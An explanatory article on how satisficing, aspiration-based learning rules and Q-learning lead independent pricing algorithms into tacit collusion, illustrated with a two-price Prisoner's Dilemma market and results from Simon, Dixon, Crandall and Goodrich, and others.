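# How satisficing learning rules let independent AI agents drift into tacit coordination

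## Satisficing, reinforcement learning and tacit coordination

Tacit coordination occurs when independent agents settle on a jointly profitable outcome without communicating or agreeing to do so. Economists know it mostly from markets with few sellers, where it means prices above the competitive level. They call it tacit collusion there because buyers pay the higher prices. Interest in the subject has grown as software has taken over price-setting. In a 2015 sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, over a third of the vendors had already automated their pricing. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) cite that figure in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* and show in simulation that simple learning programs come to charge well above the competitive level when they price against each other.

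Nobody instructed those programs to collude. One possible explanation for their behavior is satisficing, which means choosing an option that is good enough by some standard and searching further only when results fall short of it. Two sellers that both find a high price good enough have no reason to change it. Some learning rules are designed to satisfice. Q-learning, the method Calvano and colleagues used in their simulations, is instead designed to maximize long-run payoff, so any claim that Q-learners satisfice needs separate evidence.

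### A market with two prices

Two sellers compete repeatedly in the same market. In each round, each picks a high or low price without seeing the other's choice. Their profits are as follows, with the seller's own profit first and the rival's second.

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges high** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Seller charges low** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival charges high, the seller earns 3 by matching it and 5 by undercutting. If the rival charges low, the seller earns 0 by staying high and 1 by going low. Low is therefore the better reply in both cases, and the same holds for the rival. In a game played once, both charge low and earn 1 each, although they would each earn 3 if both charged high. This is the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of prices from which neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone, so low is the competitive price.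 High is the joint-profit price because the sellers together earn 6 when both charge high, compared with 5 when one undercuts and 2 when both charge low.

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the high price as cooperation and the low price as defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls the four payoffs the temptation T for the lone defector (here 5), the reward R for mutual cooperation (3), the punishment P for mutual defection (1) and the sucker's payoff S for the lone cooperator (0). The ordering T > R > P > S creates the dilemma. A further condition, R ≥ ½(T + S), matters when the game repeats. It holds here because 3 exceeds 2.5, so sellers that took turns undercutting each other would earn less than sellers that both kept the high price.

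When the game is repeated, charging the high price can be rational even for an agent that calculates everything. Suppose each seller charges the high price until the other undercuts, and the low price from then on. A unit of profit in the next round is worth δ now, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. Staying high is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). Undercutting earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Staying high is at least as good whenever δ is ½ or more. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) derive the same threshold for two sellers of an identical product in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission.

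That argument assumes that sellers know the payoffs and foresee the price war. Learning agents begin without that knowledge or foresight. They have only a record of payoffs from past rounds and a rule for using it to set the next price.

### Satisficing and the aspiration level

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon argued that the standard theory of choice demands too much of people. It requires them to rank all outcomes and calculate what each option leads to, and he saw no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity. He proposed a simpler rule that sorts payoffs into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, with the aspiration level as the boundary. In his example, a man selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable, so offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, even though he would prefer the larger one. Simon's first reason for treating them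 alike is that the seller may never have both offers at once, because he has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon recalled that he had named this method satisficing, in which search ends at the first option that meets the aspiration.

Optimisers and satisficers can both use a threshold, but they arrive at it differently. In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon worked out the acceptance price that maximises the expected proceeds from selling the house. It equals what the owner can expect to get by waiting, and to compute it he needs nearly complete knowledge of the offers to come. A satisficing owner starts with a high acceptance price, watches what people offer and adjusts.

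Aspirations also move. Simon expected them to rise when good options are easy to find and to fall when they are scarce, and later work turned this into explicit rules for artificial agents. Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, study a rule that needs no information about the other agent, not even that one exists. If the last payoff was at or above the aspiration level, the agent repeats its action. Otherwise it draws at random from all its actions, including the one that has just disappointed. It then updates the aspiration level A with the payoff r it received:

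A ← λA + (1 − λ)r

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 makes aspirations slow to change. Suppose λ is 0.9 and both sellers charge the high price with an aspiration of 2. Each earns 3, which exceeds its aspiration, so it repeats the high price and its aspiration rises to 2.1. The aspiration keeps climbing towards 3 but never passes it, so neither seller ever changes its price. This is lock-in, a state that the learning process rarely or never leaves. Two sellers that charge the low price with aspirations of 0.8 also lock in, because a profit of 1 satisfies them. Satisficing by itself favours neither price, but the starting aspirations matter. Crandall and Goodrich report that in a many-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents using the rule reach efficient outcomes if their starting aspirations are high enough.

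What happens when one seller undercuts anyway? Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994), in *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games*, follow the consequences for learners that raise the probability of an action after a payoff above their aspiration and lower it after a payoff below. In the two-price market, with aspirations near 3 and the adjustments drawn as clean switches, the episode takes three steps:

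1. One seller goes low. It earns 5, is satisfied and stays low. Its rival earns 0, is dissatisfied and goes low as well.
2. Both now earn 1. Both are dissatisfied, and both change price.
3. Both are back at the high price.

Neither seller predicts what the other will do, although this resembles a short price war that punishes the undercutter. They return to the high price because a profit of 1 satisfies neither of them. The punishment is weak, since the undercutter earns 5 and then 1, for a total of 6, the same as two rounds at the high price. An agent that discounted the future even slightly would therefore gain by undercutting.

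The sequence follows a rule known as win-stay, lose-shift, in which an agent repeats its last action if the result was satisfactory and changes it if not. Here the designer builds it into the agent as a learning rule. Bendor and colleagues contrast such agents with learners that observe a rival's past moves, form a belief about its next one and compute the best reply. A best-reply learner must know its own payoff table, and in the two-price market it would always charge the low price, because that is the better reply to either price.

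### Q-learning

Christopher Watkins proposed Q-learning in 1989 for a single decision maker in an environment whose rules stay fixed. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each situation s. This number estimates the total discounted payoff from taking the action now and choosing well afterwards. In the two-price market, an agent with one-period memory distinguishes four situations, one for each pair of prices in the last round. With two actions in each situation, its table has eight cells.

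After each round the agent corrects a single cell, the one for the situation it was in and the action it took. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, write the correction in the usual form, given here with δ for the discount factor:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + δ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the payoff just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is the table's highest estimate for any action a′ in s′. The term in brackets is the error in the old estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that error the agent corrects in each update.

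One update worked by hand shows the difference from an aspiration rule. Let α be 0.1 and δ be 0.9. Both sellers charged the high price in the last round, and for that situation one seller's table has 28 for high and 20 for low. That seller now tries the low price while its rival stays high, and earns 5. Its best estimate for the new situation is 15, so the payoff plus the discounted future is 5 + 0.9 × 15 = 18.5, which is 1.5 less than the old estimate of 20. The seller lowers that estimate by a tenth of the gap, to 19.85. Its estimate of undercutting has fallen even though it just earned the largest profit the game offers, because its estimate for the situation that follows is so low. An aspiration learner content with 3 would have taken the 5 as a reason to keep undercutting.

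To estimate the values in its table accurately, the agent has to try actions that currently look inferior, usually through epsilon-greedy exploration. In the version of Calvano and colleagues, the agent picks at random from all its actions with probability ε, the exploration rate, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate, called the greedy action. With two prices and ε at 0.1, it charges the lower-rated price in 5 per cent of rounds, because half of its random picks are the greedy price. Bertrand and colleagues define ε as the probability of playing the other action, so in their version an ε of 0.1 means 10 per cent of rounds.

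Many simulations let the exploration rate ε shrink towards zero over time. If it shrinks slowly enough, Q-learning converges to the best policy for a lone agent in a fixed environment. This guarantee doesn't apply when two Q-learners interact, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing as it learns.

Once the seller above and its rival stop exploring, both charge the high price in every round. The seller's estimate for the high price rises from 28 to 28.02 and continues slowly towards 30, the value of earning 3 for ever. Its estimate for the low price stays at 19.85, because it updates only the estimate for the price it charges. If the rival would have kept charging high regardless, undercutting in every round would have been worth 5/(1 − 0.9), or 50, but the seller will never find out. Its behaviour now looks much like satisficing, because it keeps the high price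 as long as the estimate for that price stays above 19.85, which serves as an aspiration level. However, nobody chose 19.85 as a standard of what is good enough; it is an estimate left over from when the agent was still exploring to maximise its payoff.

Q-learners can come to resemble satisficers in another way. Bertrand and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the payoffs and starting estimates, a Q-learner playing against a copy of itself learns to cooperate after any round in which both made the same choice and to defect after any other. In the two-price market, this means repeating a price that earned 3 or 5 and changing one that earned 0 or 1, which is again win-stay, lose-shift, here learned through Q-learning.

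### Two meanings of collusion

Some researchers use "collusion" to mean prices above the competitive level, whatever keeps them there. Calvano and colleagues, like most economists, also require a punishment scheme, in which sellers keep prices high because any seller that undercut the others would lose more from their response than it gained. Ivaldi and colleagues state two conditions for such a scheme: the loss must be large enough to deter sellers from deviating, and once one has deviated, carrying out the punishment must be in the punishers' own interest.

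In an older simulation by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, Q-learners chose quantities instead of prices and held back output, which raises prices. Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion, but agents with no memory and no concern for the future restricted output even more. Those agents could not punish a deviation they did not remember, so Calvano and colleagues suspect that they had failed to learn their best strategy.

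The usual yardstick does not settle which kind of collusion is at work. The collusion index places an outcome on a scale from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the joint-profit price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, compute it from the average price p:

index = (p − competitive price) / (joint-profit price − competitive price)

In the market of Calvano and colleagues, the two reference prices are about 1.473 and 1.925, so an average price of 1.70 gives an index of about 0.5. Calvano and colleagues calculate the index from profits instead of prices, which can change the result. If two sellers in the two-price market take turns undercutting, they charge the high price half the time, so the price index is 0.5. Their average profit of 2.5 gives a profit index of (2.5 − 1)/(3 − 1), or 0.75. Small positive values should also be interpreted cautiously,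 because software that can choose only from a list of prices may not have the exact competitive price available. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, the next price up already yields a profit index of about 0.12.

Whether a high index is good depends on who is affected. Crandall and Goodrich treat mutual cooperation as a design goal. They want agents that, when paired with their own kind, reach an outcome that can't be improved for all of them by more than a trifle. If two robots share a corridor and have to give way to each other, the payoff table covers everyone affected, and two 3s are better than two 1s. If the agents are sellers, the table leaves out the buyers, who can be harmed by the sellers' cooperation. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) describes tacit collusion as raising profit to the detriment of consumers. The law mostly does not prohibit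 it. The OECD (2012) observes that nearly every jurisdiction condemns explicit price-fixing, while conduct that results purely from sellers' dependence on one another generally breaks no rule.

Both kinds of learner can end up locked in at the high price, but not necessarily for the same reason. Aspiration learners stay there by construction because the payoff is good enough. Q-learners may stay because they correctly estimate that the rival's response would make undercutting unprofitable, which is how Calvano and colleagues read their simulations. Alternatively, their low estimate of undercutting may be a leftover that has gone untested since exploration ended, which is closer to the conclusion of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso. Satisficing describes what keeps the Q-learners' price high only in this second case.

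## Proofs about agents that change course only when dissatisfied

Crandall and Goodrich call their aspiration rule the S-algorithm. S-agents, which follow it, search at random after a disappointing payoff. Their aspirations adapt more slowly the closer the weight λ is to 1. The rule never compares actions, so anything S-agents achieve together comes from satisficing alone.

The S-algorithm simplifies an older rule from economics. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, studied pairs of players who may switch actions after a payoff below their aspiration, with a probability that depends on the size of the shortfall. In a rule of this kind from *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma, 2011), a player always keeps its action after a satisfactory payoff. After an unsatisfactory one, the probability of keeping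 it falls in proportion to the shortfall, but never below a fixed minimum. If each unit of shortfall lowers the probability by 0.2, a seller with an aspiration of 3 keeps its price with probability 0.6 after a profit of 1 and 0.4 after a profit of 0. An S-agent with two prices keeps its price with probability ½ after any shortfall, which makes its behaviour easy to work out by hand.

### Eight rounds to the high price

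Suppose both sellers' aspirations in the two-price market stay above 1 and no higher than 3. A seller is then satisfied with a payoff of 3 from joint high prices or 5 from undercutting, but not with 1 from joint low prices or 0 from being undercut.

| Prices now | Who searches | Prices in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | Neither | Both high |
| Both low | Both | Both high (¼), both low (¼), split (½) |
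| Split | The seller at the high price | Both low (½), still split (½) |

Joint high prices are the only resting point. Let x be the average number of rounds it takes to get there from joint low prices, and y the average from a split market. Each count is one round plus whatever remains after it:

x = 1 + x/4 + y/2

y = 1 + x/2 + y/2

The equation for y simplifies to y = x + 2. Substituting that into the equation for x gives x = 8, so y = 10. A split market takes longer because the undercutter is satisfied and only its rival searches, so the sellers must reach joint low prices before they can reach joint high ones.

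This calculation treats aspirations as fixed, which is nearly true if they adapt slowly. With λ at 0.99, an aspiration of 2 stays between 1.85 and 2.23 over eight rounds. With λ at 0.5, a single round without profit lowers it to 1, and the low price is then enough to satisfy the agent.

Aspirations that start above 3 delay the lock-in but don't prevent it. While both aspirations are between 3 and 5, even joint high prices leave both sellers dissatisfied, so they don't settle on any prices. Over time, both charge high in an eighth of the rounds, both charge low in three eighths, and one charges high while the other charges low in the remaining half. Each seller's profit averages 2, which pulls its aspiration down. Once both aspirations are between 1 and 3, only joint high prices satisfy both sellers. With λ at 0.99, an aspiration takes 110 rounds to fall from 3 to 1 even if the seller earns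 nothing. If both aspirations stay between 1 and 3 for 100 rounds, the chance that the sellers still haven't locked in is about one in 100,000.

### How an undercut unravels

A satisfied S-agent never changes its price, so an undercut has to come from an accident or from outside the rule. Suppose one of two sellers locked in at the high price cuts to the low price by accident. In the earlier example, where switches involved no random draws, both sellers were back at the high price after two rounds and the undercutter lost nothing. Random draws make the episode longer and more expensive. It lasts ten rounds on average, counting the undercut itself. The undercutter is alone at the low price in four of them, both sellers are low in four, and the rival alone is low in two. The undercutter earns 4 × 5 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 24 and the rival earns 14, whereas each would have earned 30 from ten rounds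 at the high price.

The return to the high price can take longer if the undercutter's aspiration was within 0.02 of 3. With λ at 0.99, the undercutter's first profit of 5 then raises its aspiration above 3, and the high price will not satisfy it again until some rounds with lower profits bring the aspiration back down.

A rival that deliberately charges the low price and keeps doing so does better, at least for a while. The S-agent searches, charging the high price in half the rounds, so the rival averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3, the same as before. The S-agent averages 0.5, and with λ at 0.99 its aspiration falls from 3 to 1 in about 160 rounds. The low price then satisfies it, and the rival earns only 1 per round. Because the rival gains from the first undercut at once and loses only later, it would come out ahead if its discount factor were below roughly 0.97. The threshold was ½ against a seller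 that answers any undercut with low prices forever. Aspiration learning therefore sustains high prices well when both sellers follow the rule, but poorly when one of them calculates its most profitable strategy.

### Low aspirations and the role of trembles

Two sellers with aspirations between 0 and 1 can lock in either the high price or the low price. When one prices high and the other low, only the high-priced seller searches, so they stay split until that seller also goes low. If the opening prices are random and aspirations barely change, the sellers lock in the low price three times out of four.

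Karandikar and colleagues removed this dependence on the starting point by adding trembles. In each period, there is a small probability that a player's aspiration jumps to a random value around its current level. They proved that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players cooperate most of the time in the long run if aspirations adapt slowly enough and trembles are rare enough. They also studied two-player games of coordination and common interest.

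Chasparis and colleagues prove that without trembles, play under their version of the rule eventually settles permanently on one combination of actions, whatever the number of players and actions. From every starting point, there is a positive probability that the players never leave their opening actions, however poor these are. Trembles make players try other actions again. As trembles become rarer, the share of time that play spends at each combination approaches a value that does not depend on the starting point.

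The reason those shares favour cooperation is easiest to see in the two-price market, again with λ at 0.99. Suppose both sellers have long charged the low price and their aspirations are close to 1. A tremble lifts one seller's aspiration to 1.5. That seller starts to search and charges the high price in about half the rounds. The first time it does, its rival earns 5, which raises the rival's aspiration to about 1.04. A profit of 1 now satisfies neither seller, and they usually find the high price before their aspirations fall back.

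A tremble of the same size at the high price, from 3 to 3.5, also starts a search, but this one leads back to high prices. During the search, the disturbed seller earns 2.5 a round on average and its rival about 1.7. After about 70 rounds, their aspirations have fallen to about 3 and 2.3, and joint high prices are again the only pair that satisfies both. One tremble is therefore often enough to end a lock-in at low prices, while sellers at high prices usually return to them.

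This argument depends on slow adaptation, which may also be in an agent's own interest. Napel (2002) studied a similar satisficing rule in a small ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses it. Play became efficient in the limit, and in his numerical experiments, players who adjusted their aspirations slowly got the better bargains.

The 1998 theorem covers only games with two players and two actions each. Chasparis and colleagues write that their paper "develops (and corrects)" the model for larger games, but they prove efficient play only for coordination games, in which some set of outcomes is at least as good for every player as any outcome outside it. The two-price market does not qualify, because a firm that undercuts alone earns more than it would if every firm charged the high price.

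### Aspirations set by the rest of the economy

So far each seller's aspiration has come from its own past profits. Dixon (2000), in *Keeping up with the Joneses*, derives it from the capital market instead. A firm that earns less than normal profit for long risks bankruptcy, a takeover or the replacement of its managers, and Dixon takes normal profit to be the average across the whole economy. His economy consists of a very large number of identical markets with two firms in each. Firms that earn at least their aspiration carry on as before, and the others experiment. He makes three assumptions:

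- Two firms can reach their highest combined profit while earning equal amounts.
- In the long run, no firm's aspiration is below the economy's average profit, and none is above what each firm earns at the joint maximum.
- A firm that experiments chooses each available strategy with at least some fixed probability γ, which may be tiny but not zero.

Under these assumptions, if any positive share of markets ever reaches the joint-profit outcome, that share tends to 1 (Dixon's Theorem 1). Perfect collusion then spreads throughout the economy, although no firm communicates with its rival, predicts its actions or needs to know that it exists.

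The proof tracks how markets move between types. A market at the joint maximum never leaves it, because no aspiration exceeds what its firms earn there, so the share of such markets never falls. In markets where both firms earn the same amount but less than they aspire to, both firms experiment, and at least a fraction γ² of these markets moves to the joint maximum in every round. These inflows can't add up to more than the whole economy, so the share of markets supplying them must fall to zero. Disappointed firms in markets with unequal profits also experiment, and a minimum fraction of their markets moves to equal profits in each round, so the share of these markets falls to zero as well. In the limit every firm earns at least the average, which is possible only if all firms earn the same. Since some firms already earn the joint maximum, all of them must.

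An economy of two-price markets meets the first assumption, because firms earn 3 each when both charge the high price and average only 2.5 when their prices differ. As long as at least one firm charges the high price in a positive share of markets, average profit exceeds 1, so every firm earning 1 from the low price is dissatisfied. The economy then moves to collusion from every starting point except the one where all firms charge the low price.

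Dixon also simulated an economy of Cournot duopolies, markets in which two firms choose quantities and the price falls as total output rises. Each firm had 21 possible outputs, and a firm that experimented picked one at random. Average profit converged to the joint maximum of 0.125 per firm, but it fell sharply whenever it overtook the profit from a common pair of outputs, because the firms in all the markets at that pair began to experiment at once. Early on, more markets gathered at the competitive pair, where each firm earns 1/9, than at the joint maximum. Those markets left the competitive pair once the average passed 1/9. Convergence was slow because a market in which both firms experiment has only a 1 in 441 chance of landing on the joint maximum.

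### Where Dixon's theorem fails

Dixon's examples show how much each assumption contributes. In his Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each firm 2 and mutual defection pays each 1, while a lone defector earns a and its rival earns nothing. If a is 6, a split market, where only one firm defects, earns 3 per firm on average. Firms would then do better to take turns defecting than to cooperate, so the first assumption fails. With random experiments, average profit rises above 2, and even cooperating firms become dissatisfied. Markets therefore keep moving among cooperation, defection and a split. At any time, an eighth of them cooperate, three eighths defect and half are split, for an average profit of 2.125. (Dixon prints the last two shares the other way round, but that would make the average 1.875.) Firms no longer lock into cooperation, but they still earn slightly more than it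 would pay them, though less than the 3 they could earn by taking turns.

The theorem also fails if disappointed firms switch to the best reply to their rival's current strategy instead of searching at random. In a Prisoner's Dilemma the best reply is always to defect, so markets that cooperated from the start continue to do so, while every split market turns to mutual defection and stays there. This case bears directly on the role of satisficing because the firms still use an aspiration to decide when to change, and maximise only when they choose what to change to. Any chance of error, however small, restores Dixon's result eventually, but this may take a very long time. If each firm errs once in a hundred experiments, both firms in a defecting market err together only once in 10,000 rounds.

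Aspirations can also be too high. If firms aspired to the highest profit any firm had ever made, even the joint maximum would not satisfy them. A related problem arises when one firm in each market always earns a little less than its rival. That firm falls below the average when everyone colludes, so it starts to experiment. Dixon fixes this by allowing inefficient firms a somewhat lower aspiration. Collusion then survives, but some economies that start with low average profits remain stuck at mutual defection. The smaller the gap between the firms, the fewer such starting points there are. Dixon conjectures, but does not prove, that the result extends to markets with more than two firms and to markets that new firms can enter.

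### Compared with whom, and matched with whom

In *Cooperation as a Result of Learning with Aspiration Levels*, Oechssler (2001; journal version 2002) similarly shows that win-stay, lose-shift learning produces cooperation in a class of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma and Cournot oligopoly. In his model, the rule is built into the agents, and the aspiration level in each round is the population's current average payoff.

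Whether firms compete or collude can depend on whom they compare themselves with. Dixon contrasts his model with a 1997 paper by Vega-Redondo, in which the firms in a single Cournot market imitate whichever of them does best. Within one market, the firm that produces more also earns more, so imitation raises output until price competition has removed all profits. In Dixon's model, firms take their aspirations from the wider economy. When a market drifts toward competition, it falls behind the others and its firms begin to search for something better, which leads to collusion.

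Repeated meetings between the same two firms matter just as much. Vega-Redondo and Palomino (1999), in *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, study a large population whose members meet a new partner every period. All agents share one aspiration level, which follows a population statistic such as the average payoff, and dissatisfied agents switch actions at a rate that increases with their dissatisfaction. They find that if agents respond strongly enough to disappointment, the fraction who cooperate settles at a constant level that is always above zero and below half.

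The payoffs in the two-price market explain the ceiling of one half. Let c be the share of sellers that charge the high price, and let the common aspiration be the average profit, which lies between 1 and 3 whenever both prices are in use. A seller at the high price is dissatisfied if it meets one at the low price, and such sellers make up a share c(1 − c) of the population. A seller at the low price is dissatisfied if it meets another at the low price, and these make up a share (1 − c)². If all dissatisfied sellers switched at the same rate, the flows would balance at c = ½. But the undercut seller earns 0 while a seller in a low-price pair earns 1, so the undercut seller falls further below its aspiration and switches faster. The balance therefore lies below one half. Two sellers that meet at the high price cannot keep each other there, because each meets a different seller in the next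 round.

### More players and more actions

Real markets have more than two sellers and more than two prices. In 2003 Stimpson and Goodrich, in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, extended the aspiration rule to any number of both, and this extension is the S-algorithm in its present form. They tested it in a game where each of N agents divides M units of a resource between a private goal and a common one. An agent that contributes u units to the common goal receives

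payoff = (average contribution − k × u) / (M(1 − k))

with k between 1/N and 1. A unit contributed adds only 1/N to the average and costs its owner k, so contributing nothing is always the better choice for a single agent. If nobody contributes, everyone gets 0. If everybody contributes everything, everyone gets 1.

In one example, two agents with M = 10 start with aspirations of 1.5 and 2. At first no outcome satisfies either of them, so both choose at random and their aspirations fall. For a time, one agent can be satisfied by taking advantage of the other, but this does not last because the other keeps changing its action. The first outcome that satisfies both agents is usually full contribution by both, and they stay there.

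With two agents, the average payoff in simulations stayed high as the number of actions grew, because agents that missed full cooperation mostly settled close to it. Adding agents lowered the payoff more than adding actions did. With ten agents and a moderate number of actions, the average fell towards 0.5. Q-learners, which try to maximise their payoff, cooperated less reliably than the satisficing agents in the same game and usually ended up contributing nothing. Crandall and Goodrich later put the Q-learners' rate of cooperation at 40 per cent with two agents and 20 per cent with ten.

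Stimpson and Goodrich also proved a result about an S-agent among rivals that never contribute. If its aspiration starts at 0 or above and adapts slowly enough, it learns to contribute nothing as well, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The argument rests on a window of time. Once the aspiration has fallen below 0, contributing nothing is at first the only satisfactory action, and the agent has to hit on it before the aspiration sinks far enough to make a small contribution acceptable too. The window lasts at least

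T = log((M − 1)/M) / log λ − 1

rounds, and the agent finds the right action within it with probability at least 1 − (M/(M + 1))ᵀ. For M = 10 and λ = 0.99, this guarantees a probability of only about 0.6. With λ = 0.999 it exceeds 0.9999, but the agent needs about ten times as long to settle.

A similar window explains how S-agents cooperate with each other. Crandall and Goodrich (2004), in *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing*, call an outcome efficient, within a tolerance ε, if no other outcome improves on it for everyone by more than ε. Aspirations that start high and sink slowly spend a long time at levels where only efficient outcomes satisfy all the agents. In a large class of games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the designer can therefore bring the probability that the agents settle on an efficient outcome as close to 1 as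 desired by raising λ. Raising λ makes the process take longer, and the theorem requires λ to approach 1 exponentially fast as agents are added.

High starting aspirations do not work in every game. In one of Crandall and Goodrich's test games, one player has a safe action that pays 88 whatever its partner does, and the best joint outcome pays that player 100 and the partner 75. If both aspirations start at 100 and fall together, the first player's reaches 88 before its partner's reaches 75, so the first player settles for the safe action, which rules out the better outcome. In any two-player game, some pair of aspirations makes an efficient outcome possible, but an agent that sees only its own payoffs cannot know which pair.

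S-agents also cannot learn to take turns. In a game where players would earn 50 each by alternating between winning and losing, S-agents never settled and averaged about 33, while Q-learners averaged 50. Sellers that follow the S-algorithm could settle on a constant high price, but not on taking turns serving the market.

### Exploitation and learned trembles

Other agents can manipulate an agent that bases its standards on its recent payoffs. Crandall and Goodrich call a learning rule secure if its long-run average payoff is nearly as high as the most the agent can guarantee itself with one fixed action, regardless of what the others do. In the two-price market, an agent can guarantee itself 1 by charging the low price. They use a technique they call pumping to show that the S-algorithm is not secure in every game.

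In their example, the S-agent has two actions: B pays 2 or 3, and A pays 4 or −9, with the opponent deciding which. The opponent can see the agent's aspiration and its next move. Whenever the agent tries A, the opponent makes it pay −9, until the agent's aspiration has dropped below 2 and B satisfies it. The opponent then lets B pay 3 for a while. Once the aspiration climbs back above 2, a payoff of 2 no longer satisfies the agent, so it tries A again. Slower adaptation reduces the losses because the aspiration stays closer to what the agent actually earns over time, but it offers no guarantee. If the agent also has an action that never pays more than 1.8, repeating this cycle will eventually leave it content with that action for good.

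Such an opponent knows more than any real competitor would, but ordinary learning programs can also exploit an S-agent. One is WoLF-PHC, a variant of Q-learning that can learn to randomise and adapts faster when it is losing. In that three-action game, it held an S-agent below its guarantee when λ was 0.99, but not when λ was 0.999.

Crandall and Goodrich's remedy is a version of the rule called SALT, for S-algorithm with Learned Trembles. A SALT agent first plays at random to estimate its highest possible payoff and the payoff it can guarantee. It then follows the S-algorithm, starting from an aspiration just above the highest payoff. Now and then it resets its aspiration to a new value and records the average payoff it earns until the next reset. It increasingly picks the values that paid best. The guaranteed payoff is always an option, and when the agent picks it, it plays the safe action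 until the next reset, regardless of what happens.

This last provision makes SALT secure against any opponent in any repeated game of this type. Every stretch of safe play earns at least the guaranteed payoff. If an opponent exploits the agent whenever it aspires to more, the records for those higher aspirations fall below the record for safe play, and the agent learns to play safe. The proof requires that the agent keep resetting its aspiration indefinitely and that it increasingly choose the values with the highest payoffs.

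With the same records, agents that play each other no longer depend on their starting aspirations. In the game with the safe payoff of 88, the player with the safe action learned to reset its aspiration to about 100, its partner learned to reset its own to about 75, and they reached the outcome that S-agents with high starting aspirations had missed. But SALT learns more slowly than the S-algorithm, and in the contribution game its results fell sharply as agents were added, unless the designer made it slower to commit to the aspirations that had yielded the highest payoffs.

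SALT is also no longer a pure satisficer. It still accepts or rejects actions by comparing payoffs with an aspiration, but it selects aspirations by estimating which one yields the highest payoff, and its resets become rarer with experience, much as exploration does in many Q-learners. This extra layer brought no advantage in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Crandall and Goodrich simulated a population that began with equal shares of SALT, the S-algorithm, Q-learning, WoLF-PHC and a regret-minimising rule, and let the more successful rules spread. After 1,000 generations, the S-algorithm held 84 per cent of the population and SALT the other 16, because SALT's occasional resets slightly reduced its payoff in every match.

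## Gradual reinforcement against an aspiration level

An S-agent may abandon its price after a single bad round. In the 1950s the psychologists Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller described a more gradual learner, which only shifts the probabilities of its actions after each payoff. Bendor and colleagues later studied learners of this kind. Like an S-agent, such a learner is a satisficer by design and never compares its actions with one another, but it responds to the size of a success or failure.

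Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, use a version in which the agent first turns its payoff r into a stimulus s between −1 and 1. It divides the distance from its aspiration A by the largest such distance that any payoff in the game could produce:

s = (r − A) / max |payoff − A|

It then revises the probability p of the action it just took, with a learning rate ℓ between 0 and 1:

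p ← p + ℓs(1 − p) if s ≥ 0

p ← p + ℓsp if s < 0

A satisfactory payoff closes a fraction of the gap between p and certainty, and an unsatisfactory one removes a fraction of p itself.

Suppose both sellers in the two-price market have an aspiration of 2 and a learning rate of ½. The largest distance between a profit and the aspiration is 5 − 2 = 3, so profits of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give stimuli of 1, ⅓, −⅓ and −⅔. Both sellers start by charging the high price with probability 0.5. Three rounds happen to go as follows.

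| Round | Prices | Profits | Probability of the high price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both high | 3, 3 | 0.58, 0.58 |
| 2 | First seller low, second high | 5, 0 | 0.29, 0.39 |
| 3 | Both low | 1, 1 | 0.41, 0.49 |

In round 2, the undercutter's probability of charging low rises from 0.42 to 0.71, halfway to certainty, while its rival's probability of charging high falls by a third. In round 3, each seller's probability of charging low falls by a sixth. If the sellers switched outright, both would return to the high price after that round. With gradual adjustment, the chance that both charge high in round 4 is only 20 per cent.

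### Aspirations that match experience

An aspiration of 2 is arbitrary, and a seller that earned 3 in every round would presumably come to expect more than 2. In their 1994 paper, Bendor and colleagues therefore require aspirations to equal the long-run average payoffs that learning with those aspirations produces. They also require the outcome to persist despite trembles, in which a player occasionally starts again with random probabilities. Without trembles, any pair of prices could meet the first requirement, including low prices from both sellers with aspirations of exactly 1.

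Joint high prices meet both requirements. If both aspirations are just below 3, no other pair of prices satisfies both sellers, and Bendor and colleagues prove that without trembles, both sellers eventually charge high prices forever. From any starting point, the sellers have at least some fixed chance of reaching, within four rounds, a state where joint high prices are reasonably likely. From such a state, they also have a fixed chance of charging high prices forever, because each success makes the next one more likely. These chances recur until the sellers settle on high prices, so eventually they do. When trembles are rare, average profits are close to 3, which justifies the aspirations. The same argument applies to two identical Cournot firms that restrict output.

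The consistency requirement also rules out most compromises. Suppose two sellers averaged 2 each and aspired to 2. Joint high prices would satisfy both, so they would eventually settle on those prices permanently and earn 3 each, and their aspirations would no longer match their profits. These learners can sustain very few average payoffs, whereas fully rational players in a repeated game can sustain a wide range.

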